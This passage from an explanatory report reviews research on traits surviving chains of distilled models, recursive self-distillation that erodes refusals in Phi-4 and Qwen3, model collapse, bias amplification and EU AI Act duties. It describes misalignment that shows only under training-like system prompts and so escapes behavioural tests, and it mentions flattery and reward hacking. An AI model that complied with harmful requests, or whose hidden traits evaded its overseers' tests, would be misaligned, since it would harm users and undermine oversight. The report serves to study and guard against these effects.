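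CTGT next plans to distil a Chinese teacher into a Chinese base model such as Qwen, the setup in which Gorlla thinks transfer is most likely. That test would remove one of the conditions that may have blocked transfer. If Qwen already censors its answers to many of the questions, though, its scores will have less room to rise, so a second null result would be harder to interpret than the first.

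## Ten generations of students, and models trained on themselves

The experiments described so far stopped after one teacher had trained one student. Real chains are longer, and the audit by Adhikesaven and colleagues found some with up to eight steps. If each step weakened a trait a little, a long chain might eventually remove it. Xie and Hu listed this as a question worth investigating in August 2026. A month later, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of students. In an October 2026 experiment, a safe model trained on its own answers ended up complying with nearly every harmful request.

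### An owl preference over ten generations

A lineage is a chain of models in which each produces the training data for the next. Every model in this experiment began as a fresh copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a trait could reach the next generation only through the data.

The researchers made the first teacher, generation zero, by fine-tuning a copy on 90 short questions and answers. Every answer named the owl, even when the question was about a calming sound or an ideal evening. The teacher then continued 30,000 random number sequences. A filter kept only outputs made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and generation one trained on those. Generation one wrote the numbers for generation two, and so on up to generation ten. The researchers ran three lineages, and in each only generation zero trained on text about owls.

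They measured each model in two ways, using 20 new questions that asked it to choose an animal. One was a keyword screen, which measured the share of answers containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". A model can mention owls without preferring them, so a human annotator and seven language models checked 340 answers without seeing the screen's results. The annotator agreed with the screen on all 340, and a majority of the seven models agreed with it on 339.

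The activation probe measures what happened inside the model. The researchers took the average difference between a teacher's activations and the base model's at the end of a question, which gives the direction in which the owl training moved the teacher. To score a lineage, they combined the directions of the other two lineages' teachers and scaled the result to length one. With v as that direction,

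probe score = v · (student's activations − base model's activations)

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers and v was (0.6, 0.8). A student whose activations had moved by (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If its teacher scored 5, the student would have kept 40 percent of the teacher's movement along v.

| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Probe score as a share of the teacher's |
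|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The untreated base model mentioned no owls in 300 answers, so the preference clearly survived. The largest loss came at the first step, the only one at which the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps, each generation kept on average

(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) = 90%

of its predecessor's rate. The losses also shrank, from about 14 percent per step up to generation five to about 7 percent after it.

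The probe score fell even more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^−0.11, where k is the generation number. Doubling k lowers the score by about 7 percent, since 2^−0.11 is 0.93. If that curve continued, generation 100 would have 45 percent of the teacher's score. Ten generations are too few to confirm this, or to tell whether the owl answers would eventually disappear or level off.

### A preference that some tests miss

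Qwen2.5 comes with a default system prompt, which the researchers kept while training every generation. They then repeated the questions with an empty system prompt and with one that identified the model as ChatGPT.

| System prompt in the test | Teachers' answers mentioning owls | Generation-ten answers mentioning owls | Generation-ten probe score, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
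| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| Empty | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 97% | 1.7% | 67% |

With the empty prompt, the tenth generation showed no preference for owls, but its probe score was positive on all 20 questions. The teachers still mentioned owls 80 percent of the time with that prompt, so the screen could detect the preference there. Vo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the students had tied the preference to the system prompt they were trained with. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier removed the default prompt from both training and testing, and the preference still transferred. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the prompt setup is the same in training and testing.

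A positive probe score might be a leftover with no effect on behaviour. To check, the researchers took the difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the base model's, and added it to the base model's activations as it wrote. With an empty system prompt, the base model then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers, although the students never did so in that setting. This shows that the students' internal change can produce the preference. But the added vector was almost as large as the activations it changed, so the result does not show that the change would produce the preference in ordinary use.

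A clean result on a behavioural test therefore covers only the settings tested. Asking more questions with the empty prompt would not have helped much, because the students mentioned no owls in 180 answers. A test of 20 answers under Qwen's default prompt would have had about a 1 percent chance of missing the preference. A tester who knows which system prompt a developer used in training can include it, but outsiders often don't know.

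The same problem affects harmful behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure computer code and harmless conversation. On standard questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the share was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem either.

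The probe cannot simply replace behavioural tests, because it requires the original teachers and someone has to know which trait to look for. The researchers also tried directions computed from the base model alone, which an auditor without the teachers could build. But a control direction unrelated to owls also gave positive scores, about as high as those from a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins.

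### The lineage that died out

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But they differed in how well they followed the instruction to write only numbers. The share of outputs that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, depending on the teacher.

The researchers also followed the worst of these teachers through ten generations. Only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed, and its first student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about the base model's rate on the same questions. To test whether the small dataset caused this, the researchers trained students on 444 examples from a successful teacher. Those students mentioned owls in 3.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.7 percent for a student trained on all of that teacher's usable examples. The shortage of data was therefore enough to explain the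 failure, and the trait might have passed to later students if a developer had asked for more outputs.

Two other teachers, trained with larger adapters, mentioned owls in 72 and 83 percent of sampled outputs when asked for numbers. The filter removed those outputs, and the teachers' first students mentioned owls in at most 1.7 percent of answers. A filter can therefore work well against a teacher that displays its trait openly, partly because so little training data is left after filtering.

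As a neutral control, the researchers started a lineage from an untreated copy of the base model and ran it for two generations. Its probe scores stayed close to zero, and adding its student's internal change to the base model never made it mention owls. Training on numbers alone therefore does not create the preference, at least over two generations. In the lineage that died out, students under the default prompt still had 15 to 18 percent of their teacher's probe score, yet adding their internal change to the base model almost never made it mention owls. A positive probe score is therefore weak evidence that a preference has survived unless other tests support it.

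The choice of seeds also limits the result. The researchers fixed one of the three successful lineages in advance, but picked the other two because a high share of their teachers' outputs passed the filter. The 21.1 percent figure therefore comes from chains selected partly for their ability to transmit, and a randomly chosen teacher might do much worse. All the chains used the same base model, small adapters and a strong, harmless preference.

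### Fresh copies and continued training

Each of these students started from a fresh copy of the base model, so nothing could build up in the weights from one generation to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, flattery and superstitious optimism, and repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' outputs.

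When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and one lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Growth was rare, and a small change in the setup could stop it. In one setting, a trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but faded when it had trained on 26. Models whose traits grew usually wrote worse, and some answers became little more than strings of emojis.

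The results changed when the researchers carried the weights over from round to round and used preference optimisation. They always treated the newest model's answers as better than the original model's, as a company might if its users kept favouring the latest version. Traits then reliably grew stronger, and the models often remained coherent. Restarting from the original model in each round almost always prevented this growth. Roe and colleagues explain that imitation loses something with every copy, whereas continued preference training keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

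*Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in a mathematical model of when AI systems answer and when they refuse. If each generation continues from the last, the equations have a critical point that separates cases where a capability is lost from cases where it is passed on stably.

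### A safe model trained on its own answers

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) also carried the weights over. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with some extra text in its input. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next update.

The researchers tested Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests. Before training, both models refused or gave a safe answer to every one. The extra text was a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a request did not make the original models more likely to comply.

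The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, whose 440 unsafe questions included none of the training requests. The effect was strongest when the cue was "Excellent" and the model could see it while writing its training answers. Compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3. Phi-4 needed four passes through the 20 requests (80 updates) and Qwen3 needed six (120 updates). When the model wrote its answers without seeing the cue, as in on-policy distillation, the same cue produced 47 to 57 percent compliance.

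These figures are close to the worst case. The researchers saved the models at several stages of training, excluded stages where more than 5 percent of answers were nonsense, and reported results from the stage with the most harmful answers on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped training earlier could have seen a smaller increase.

In control experiments, the cue "Do not help with my request" reduced compliance or left it about the same, and ordinary fine-tuning on the original 20 safe answers reduced it slightly. Compliance also did not rise when the researchers kept the cue "Excellent" but froze the teacher at its original weights. The increase therefore depended on the teacher changing along with the student. The models' scores in school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have noticed nothing wrong.

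Random harmless questions did not cause misalignment on their own in preliminary tests, but some specially selected ones did. Mixing random harmless questions with the harmful requests gave only limited protection. The table shows compliance after training on 20 prompts with the cue "Excellent". Each result comes from one training run.

| Share of harmful requests | Phi-4, answers written with the cue | Phi-4, without it | Qwen3, answers written with the cue | Qwen3, without it |
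|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 93.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% | 48.1% |
| 25% | 89.6% | 74.9% | 71.7% | 14.0% |

Compliance rose far above its starting level in three of the four cases, even though only five of the 20 prompts were harmful requests. In the fourth case, Qwen3 became safer.

In a more realistic version, a second model played a friendly user who accepted refusals and never pressed for an answer. When this user praised each answer, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent. The simulated user had instructions to be positive about everything, so it would have praised unsafe answers too. Praise for unsafe answers cannot fully explain the rise, because compliance reached 64 percent in a variant where the user gave no praise and only stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations.

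Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities and that repetition amplifies the change. A simple example shows why a moving teacher could matter. Suppose a model's log-odds of starting to comply instead of refusing are −5, a probability of 0.7 percent, and the cue raises them by 0.5. A student of a frozen teacher can rise only to −4.5, or 1.1 percent. But if the student becomes the new teacher each time it catches up, then after 20 rounds its log-odds are

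−5 + 20 × 0.5 = 5

which is a probability of 99.3 percent. In the experiment, the models' probabilities did change most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model typically starts either to refuse or to comply. The explanation is incomplete, however. The cues initially left compliance unchanged or reduced it, and it is unclear why repetition then pushed the models towards compliance. The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, from a slight fall in compliance in the smallest model to a rise of 64 percentage points in the one with 32 billion weights.

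Training a model on its own outputs can also make it safer. *ThinkSafe* does this by steering the model towards refusal while it writes the training data. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied training that rewards a model for answering related questions consistently. Across 108 models with deliberately planted faults, it generally reduced broad misalignment and the habit of exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, but increased flattery. Developers therefore have to test how each kind of self-training affects each fault. Distillation from a separate teacher also needs testing, since *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that it can weaken refusals even when the tasks are harmless.

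### A duty to check only the first model

The owl preference began in the first model and was strongest there. A mandatory check of that model alone would have found it easily, even with an empty system prompt, while the same check on generation ten would have found nothing. But the check could not have shown which descendants would inherit the preference, because the teacher whose lineage lost it mentioned owls exactly as often as the teachers whose lineages kept it. A law restricting every descendant of a faulty first model would cover students that show the fault only in some settings and others that never acquired it.

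In the self-distillation experiment, checking only the first model would have missed the growth in compliance with harmful requests. The original models already complied with about a quarter to a third of the benchmark's requests, and the rate rose much higher over successive updates. Unlike the owl preference, this increase was not inherited from the first model. Even an accurate safety test of the original Phi-4 would have been badly out of date 80 updates later. Testing after every update would be impractical, but a duty could require a new safety test before each release, or whenever a developer has used a model as its own teacher.

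The European Union's voluntary code for the most advanced models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a company rely partly on an earlier check by classifying a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which will usually have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must not score materially higher on quick benchmarks. The company must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference in its tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. One benefit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, is that the company does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

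Phi-4 14B is not among the most advanced models, but its case shows how such a rule could fail. After self-distillation, benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following would have raised no concern, while a benchmark of refusals would have revealed the change. The company would also have known that the model's safeguards had weakened only if it had tested them again. The code does withhold the classification if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. Repeatedly training a model on its own answers now gives a company such a ground, at least until it has tested the model's refusals.

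## Model collapse and the amplification of bias

If each model in a chain trains only on text from the one before, rare words, facts and opinions can drop out, and later models have nowhere to learn them again. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on model-written data. Model collapse can occur without a faulty teacher, whereas the owl preference that lasted ten generations began with a teacher that researchers had deliberately altered.

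### Training only on the last model's text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the claim widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-weight language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used its output to train the one after.

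"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured the perplexity of successive generations of a model on real articles, with each later generation trained on the previous one's output. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also got a random tenth of the original data, the rise was minor. In one example, the ninth generation continued a passage on medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails.

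The paper describes collapse as inevitable, but its proofs assume that every generation trains only on data from the generation before and keeps no real data. The experiments kept at most a tenth of the real data. The researchers also generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. This method favours common patterns from the start, so it may account for some of the lost variety.

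A simple case shows why variety shrinks. Let the data be numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and let each "model" be just an estimated mean and variance. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous model, fits its own mean and variance, and throws the old numbers away. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore too small on average, by a factor that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give as (n − 1)/n. After g generations,

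expected variance = ((n − 1)/n)^g × original variance

With n = 100 and g = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, so about 37 percent of the variance remains. The proportion of rare values shrinks far more. If the mean stays the same, values more than three original standard deviations from it go from about 2,700 in a million to fewer than one in a million.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain's variance shrinks to zero with probability one, even when the estimate is corrected to keep the average variance over many chains constant. This happens because gains and losses multiply. A rise of 10 percent followed by a fall of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original, so the variance of a typical chain shrinks while a few chains with very large variance keep the average constant.

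With a million numbers per generation instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01 percent over a hundred generations. Commercial training sets are enormous, so this kind of sampling error mainly affects things that are rare in them. Something expected to appear once in a sample has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing, and a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will then never produce it.

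### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They compared training in which each generation's synthetic data replaced all earlier data with training in which synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data.

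"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" describes an experiment in which small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, were trained on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose with every generation when newly generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the result is about faithfulness to an original dataset, whether or not people wrote it. In a test with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The later models still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

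To explain the difference, the researchers used linear regression, which predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation contributes T examples with noise of variance σ², and the next model fits the data. Earlier work had shown that when data are replaced, the error after g generations is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × g

If data accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. Generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so the effect of its noise on the fit is scaled by 1/i, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Its middle column covers the case where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time.

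| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data therefore helps, but without the original data the error still grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for the two main regimes, replacement and accumulation. It proves that in linear regression, with probability one, replacing earlier data leads to collapse and adding to it prevents collapse.

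### Strong model collapse

Six months later, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse, however much real data surrounds it. They also used linear regression. With n now the total number of examples and p the synthetic share, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is the ordinary error, which falls as the dataset grows. The second term includes c², which measures how far the synthetic data departs from the truth. This term does not include n, so adding data cannot reduce it while the synthetic share stays the same.

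If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and a tenth of the data is synthetic, the error with 10,000 examples is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a million examples it is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, so a hundred times as much data only roughly halves the error. At a synthetic share of 1 percent, the second term falls to 0.0001, which equals the ordinary error with a million examples. The headline figure of 1 percent is correct, but a share that small matters only to a developer whose model is already very accurate.

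Dohmatob and colleagues saw the same tendency in GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, where moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. The improvement had not yet stopped, though they expected it to.

These results differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat each model's errors as fresh random noise, which partly cancels out as the pool of data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic error of fixed size, which is repeated when more data with the same error is added. The two groups also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as the point where extra data stops helping. In the accumulation table above, the dataset becomes a hundred times larger and the error ends up 63 percent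 higher than it began, which is clearly collapse by the second definition but not by the first. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) criticizes the whole field for using inconsistent definitions, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds another, error significantly higher than the same amount of natural data would give.

### What fresh data, sampling and filtering achieve

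Neither model quite matches the web, where people keep writing new text and crawlers collect it along with synthetic text. In November 2026 Turgeman and Tirer analysed that case for Gaussian data. In their setup, each round adds an unlabelled mix of samples from the true distribution and the current model. They proved that the error eventually goes to zero if the share of real data is fixed, however small it is. The same holds if the share shrinks slowly enough over time.

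| Analysis | Real data after the start | Errors in the synthetic data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The original set stays, with nothing new | New random noise from each model | Error levels off above its starting value |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of a growing dataset | A systematic error that never shrinks | Error stops falling |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Some new data in every round | Errors that shrink as the model improves | Error falls to zero, sometimes very slowly |

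How fast the error falls depends on whether synthetic data makes up more than half of each new batch. Below half, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, so doubling the data roughly halves it. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data at 90 percent synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 percent, which is unattainable in practice. Results from an experiment with a small image generator mostly matched this pattern. Every mixture that included real images produced a better model than the first, but when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped.

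*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30 percent of the internet in 2025. That is below half, but the theorem concerns the share of newly added data, which could be much higher.

The share of synthetic data also mattered in a retraining experiment on web text. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) reports ten generations with synthetic shares between 10 and 90 percent, and its fit for the logarithm of perplexity includes the term 0.181 × generations × share². By that formula, ten generations raise perplexity by about 2 percent when 10 percent of the data is synthetic, by 57 percent when half is, and more than fourfold when 90 percent is. The formula of Dohmatob and colleagues also includes the squared share, and in both formulas small shares do disproportionately little damage.

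Some rapid collapses have a more mundane cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one to how the random seed was set in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same sequence of random draws, and reusing the seed in the next generation favours the same words again. In one model, the fraction of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. Changing the seed each generation kept the fraction at 0.95, and giving each prompt its own seed kept it above 0.99.

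Seven models lost variety quickly with the repeated seed, and separate seeds prevented this in all seven. Recursive training still did harm. Of eight models run with separate seeds, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent while their vocabulary remained varied. A developer who monitored only repetition would have missed those three. Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in data released with a peer-reviewed study of model collapse, so some published rates of decline may be too high.

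Filtering a model's outputs before training another model on them can help, depending on which outputs the filter removes. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran LLaMA-2-7B through ten generations, each starting from a fresh copy and training on up to 50,000 passages written by the previous one. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 without a filter and to 0.33 when they discarded a random 30 percent of passages. When a larger model instead discarded the 30 percent that did worst on question answering, consistency and summarising, the score rose to 0.48. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15 percent with this filter, compared with 43 percent without it.

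In their review of research on collapse, Xie and Hu conclude that a fully synthetic loop inevitably collapses and that mixed training is safe if the synthetic share stays below a limit that depends on the task. They suggest synthetic shares of 60 to 90 percent for low-risk creative work, 30 to 50 percent for models that follow instructions, and at most 10 percent for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These figures are rules of thumb, and the experiments above do not establish any of them as a threshold. Their other recommendations are better supported. They advise keeping a permanent core of human data, adding synthetic data to it instead of replacing it, and avoiding generation settings that exclude unlikely words.

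Applying any limit requires knowing which text is synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that perfect detection would increase the effective amount of data about a thousandfold in a pool of a million numbers where 90 to 95 percent of each batch is synthetic. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the gain stays modest however large the pool becomes. But reliable detection does not exist, and *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

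### How a minority's share shrinks

The rare material that a training loop loses first often belongs to particular groups of people. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) observes that a dialect's distinctive words and constructions are often rare in any collection of text. In Guo and colleagues' unfiltered chains, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of its original entropy after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. By the third generation, the models had replaced uncommon verb forms such as "wrung" with forms such as "wringed."

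Chance and selection both contribute to such losses. Suppose 2 percent of a text collection is in a minority dialect, and each generation copies the frequencies of a random sample from the last. If this loop runs without outside data, one variety eventually takes over completely, and the dialect's chance of being that variety equals its starting share, 2 percent. The dialect therefore disappears in 98 percent of such loops, even though random sampling is not biased against it and its average share across many loops stays at 2 percent.

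Selection pushes in one direction. Suppose that a filter, or a setting that favours likely words, keeps dialect text only 80 percent as often as other text. Ten rounds reduce its share from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, because 0.8¹⁰ is 0.11. Fresh human text halts the decline but does not reverse it. If half of each round's data is new human writing with the original 2 percent, and the rest comes from the filtered loop, the dialect settles at about

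(0.5 × 2%) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.7%

When only a tenth of the writing is new, it settles at 0.7 percent. Turgeman and Tirer's reassuring theorem does not cover this case, because their model has no filter that selects some data over other data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work from the same year showing that biased selection can speed up collapse.

Jarvis and colleagues worry that developers trying to prevent collapse will introduce this kind of filter. A detector of synthetic text may mistake uncommon but authentic language for machine output and remove it. They also argue that communities with little text online will turn to synthetic data because collecting real data costs too much, contaminating the little text they have. These arguments are about what could happen, and *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which concerns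 the Hakka language, cautions that existing studies support plausible mechanisms but do not directly prove that minority languages are declining. AI tools might also help people write more in such languages.

### A measured rise in gender bias

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin measured how repeatedly training a model on its own outputs affects an existing bias. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the model wrote synthetic biographies and was trained on them, keeping its weights from one round to the next. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies. In the other, it wrote new biographies after seeing three real examples.

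To test for bias, the researchers gave the model human-written biographies it had not seen and had it choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women. The gap score combines the squares of these differences across all professions. The table also shows the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

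| Round | Gap, continuing real openings | MMLU | Gap, writing from examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the first version, the gap grew by almost half in five rounds, even though every synthetic biography began with real text. The gap widened in the first round, when general knowledge had barely changed, which supports the researchers' warning that bias can grow before the usual signs of collapse appear. General knowledge then fell steadily, but accuracy on professions peaked at 82 percent in round four, when the gap was widest.

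In the second version, the gap peaked in round two and then returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model scored at about chance level on MMLU and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80 to 72 percent. A model that recognises fewer professions has less room to favour one sex, so the smaller gap may reflect lost ability rather than greater fairness. In the first version, a broader score for social bias doubled, but the preference for gender stereotypes in paired sentences rose at first and finished slightly below where it began. The study is good evidence that a loop can amplify bias in a small model, but it gives little basis for predicting how much bias would grow in a large model trained on mixed data.

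### Copied bias and bias from the loop

The round-zero gap of 13.2 existed before the loop began. Qwen already scored 10.3 before any of this training, and the rest of the gap appeared during training on human biographies. A student of the round-zero model might copy this gap, as a student can copy political censorship when its data contains censored answers. The later increase to 19.4 could not be copied this way, because it was not yet in the round-zero model, and a test of that model would have found only the gap of 13.2.

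To distinguish bias copied from a teacher from bias amplified by repeated training, a researcher can compare each generation with the first teacher and with a control trained for as many rounds on human text. If the student's bias matches the teacher's after one round, copying is the simpler explanation. If it keeps growing beyond that of both the teacher and the control, the training loop is adding to it. A developer can remove a copied bias by choosing a less biased teacher. But replacing one reasonably fair teacher with another does little when sampling or filtering favours the majority in every round, so the developer must instead change the filter, the way the text is generated or the supply of human data.

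### Who could owe a duty

On the open web, the loop involves many companies and millions of users, and each contribution may be harmless by itself. Suppose half of the training data is synthetic and comes in equal parts from 1,000 sources. According to the perplexity formula in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, replacing one source's text with human writing over ten generations would lower the final perplexity by about 0.09 percent, while replacing all of the sources' text would lower it by 36 percent. A rule that holds a party responsible only if the harm would not have occurred without that party would excuse every one of the 1,000.

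A duty based on the origin of the training data fits this situation badly, since there is no single teacher model to trace or recall. The developer of the new model is the most practical party to hold responsible, because it chooses the data mixture, can keep a core of human data, and can test whether the finished model treats dialects or groups worse than its predecessor did. But a duty based on testing the model itself would miss groups that nobody thought to include in the tests, and there may be too little text to test how the model treats very small groups.

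A fixed minimum of human data would be easier to enforce, but it would burden some groups more than others. Shumailov and colleagues point out that companies that collected web text before AI writing became common have an advantage over later ones. Newcomers, and the small communities that Jarvis and colleagues worry about, would have to pay for data that established companies already have.

The companies whose models write the text could have a different duty, which is to mark their output or keep records that let others recognise it. Shumailov and colleagues propose that developers and operators share such information across the industry. Most of the benefit would go to whoever trains the next model, so a company acting alone has little reason to pay for this. *The Economics of Model Collapse* studies subsidies for recording where data comes from. Marking new output would not help identify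 unmarked text that is already online.

A third duty could fall on whoever generates or filters data for training. In one of Liu and Han's experiments, three models wrote equal shares of a common pool. With the repeated seed, two of them lost their variety and pulled the whole pool away from its starting point, but all three kept their variety when they had separate seeds. Testing the three original models would not have revealed the fault, which was a setting in the script that ran them. Xie and Hu recommend recording the generation settings and filters for every synthetic addition, and a supplier could hand over that record with the data. If the record included the seeds, a buyer could have found this fault by reading it.

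## The EU AI Act's rules for modified and distilled models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases most of its duties for AI models on the model itself, mainly on how much computation its training took. The European Commission has still had to decide who owes these duties when one company changes another's model, and how much of a teacher model's computation counts towards a student model trained on its outputs.

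### What providers must do

The rules apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission enforces the rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

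The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For a typical language model with P weights trained on D tokens, it accepts the estimate

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

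which is well above the threshold. The threshold is only an indication, however. A model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute it took, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is.

Every provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build it into their products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a provider releases its model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

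Stricter duties apply to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross that threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made an advanced model safe. The Commission can also add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP to this class if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

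A provider of any general-purpose model must document the tests it has run, but only the systemic-risk duties require it to look for dangerous behaviour. If a small student model had picked up a tendency to delete files, its provider could therefore meet all the general duties without discovering it.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

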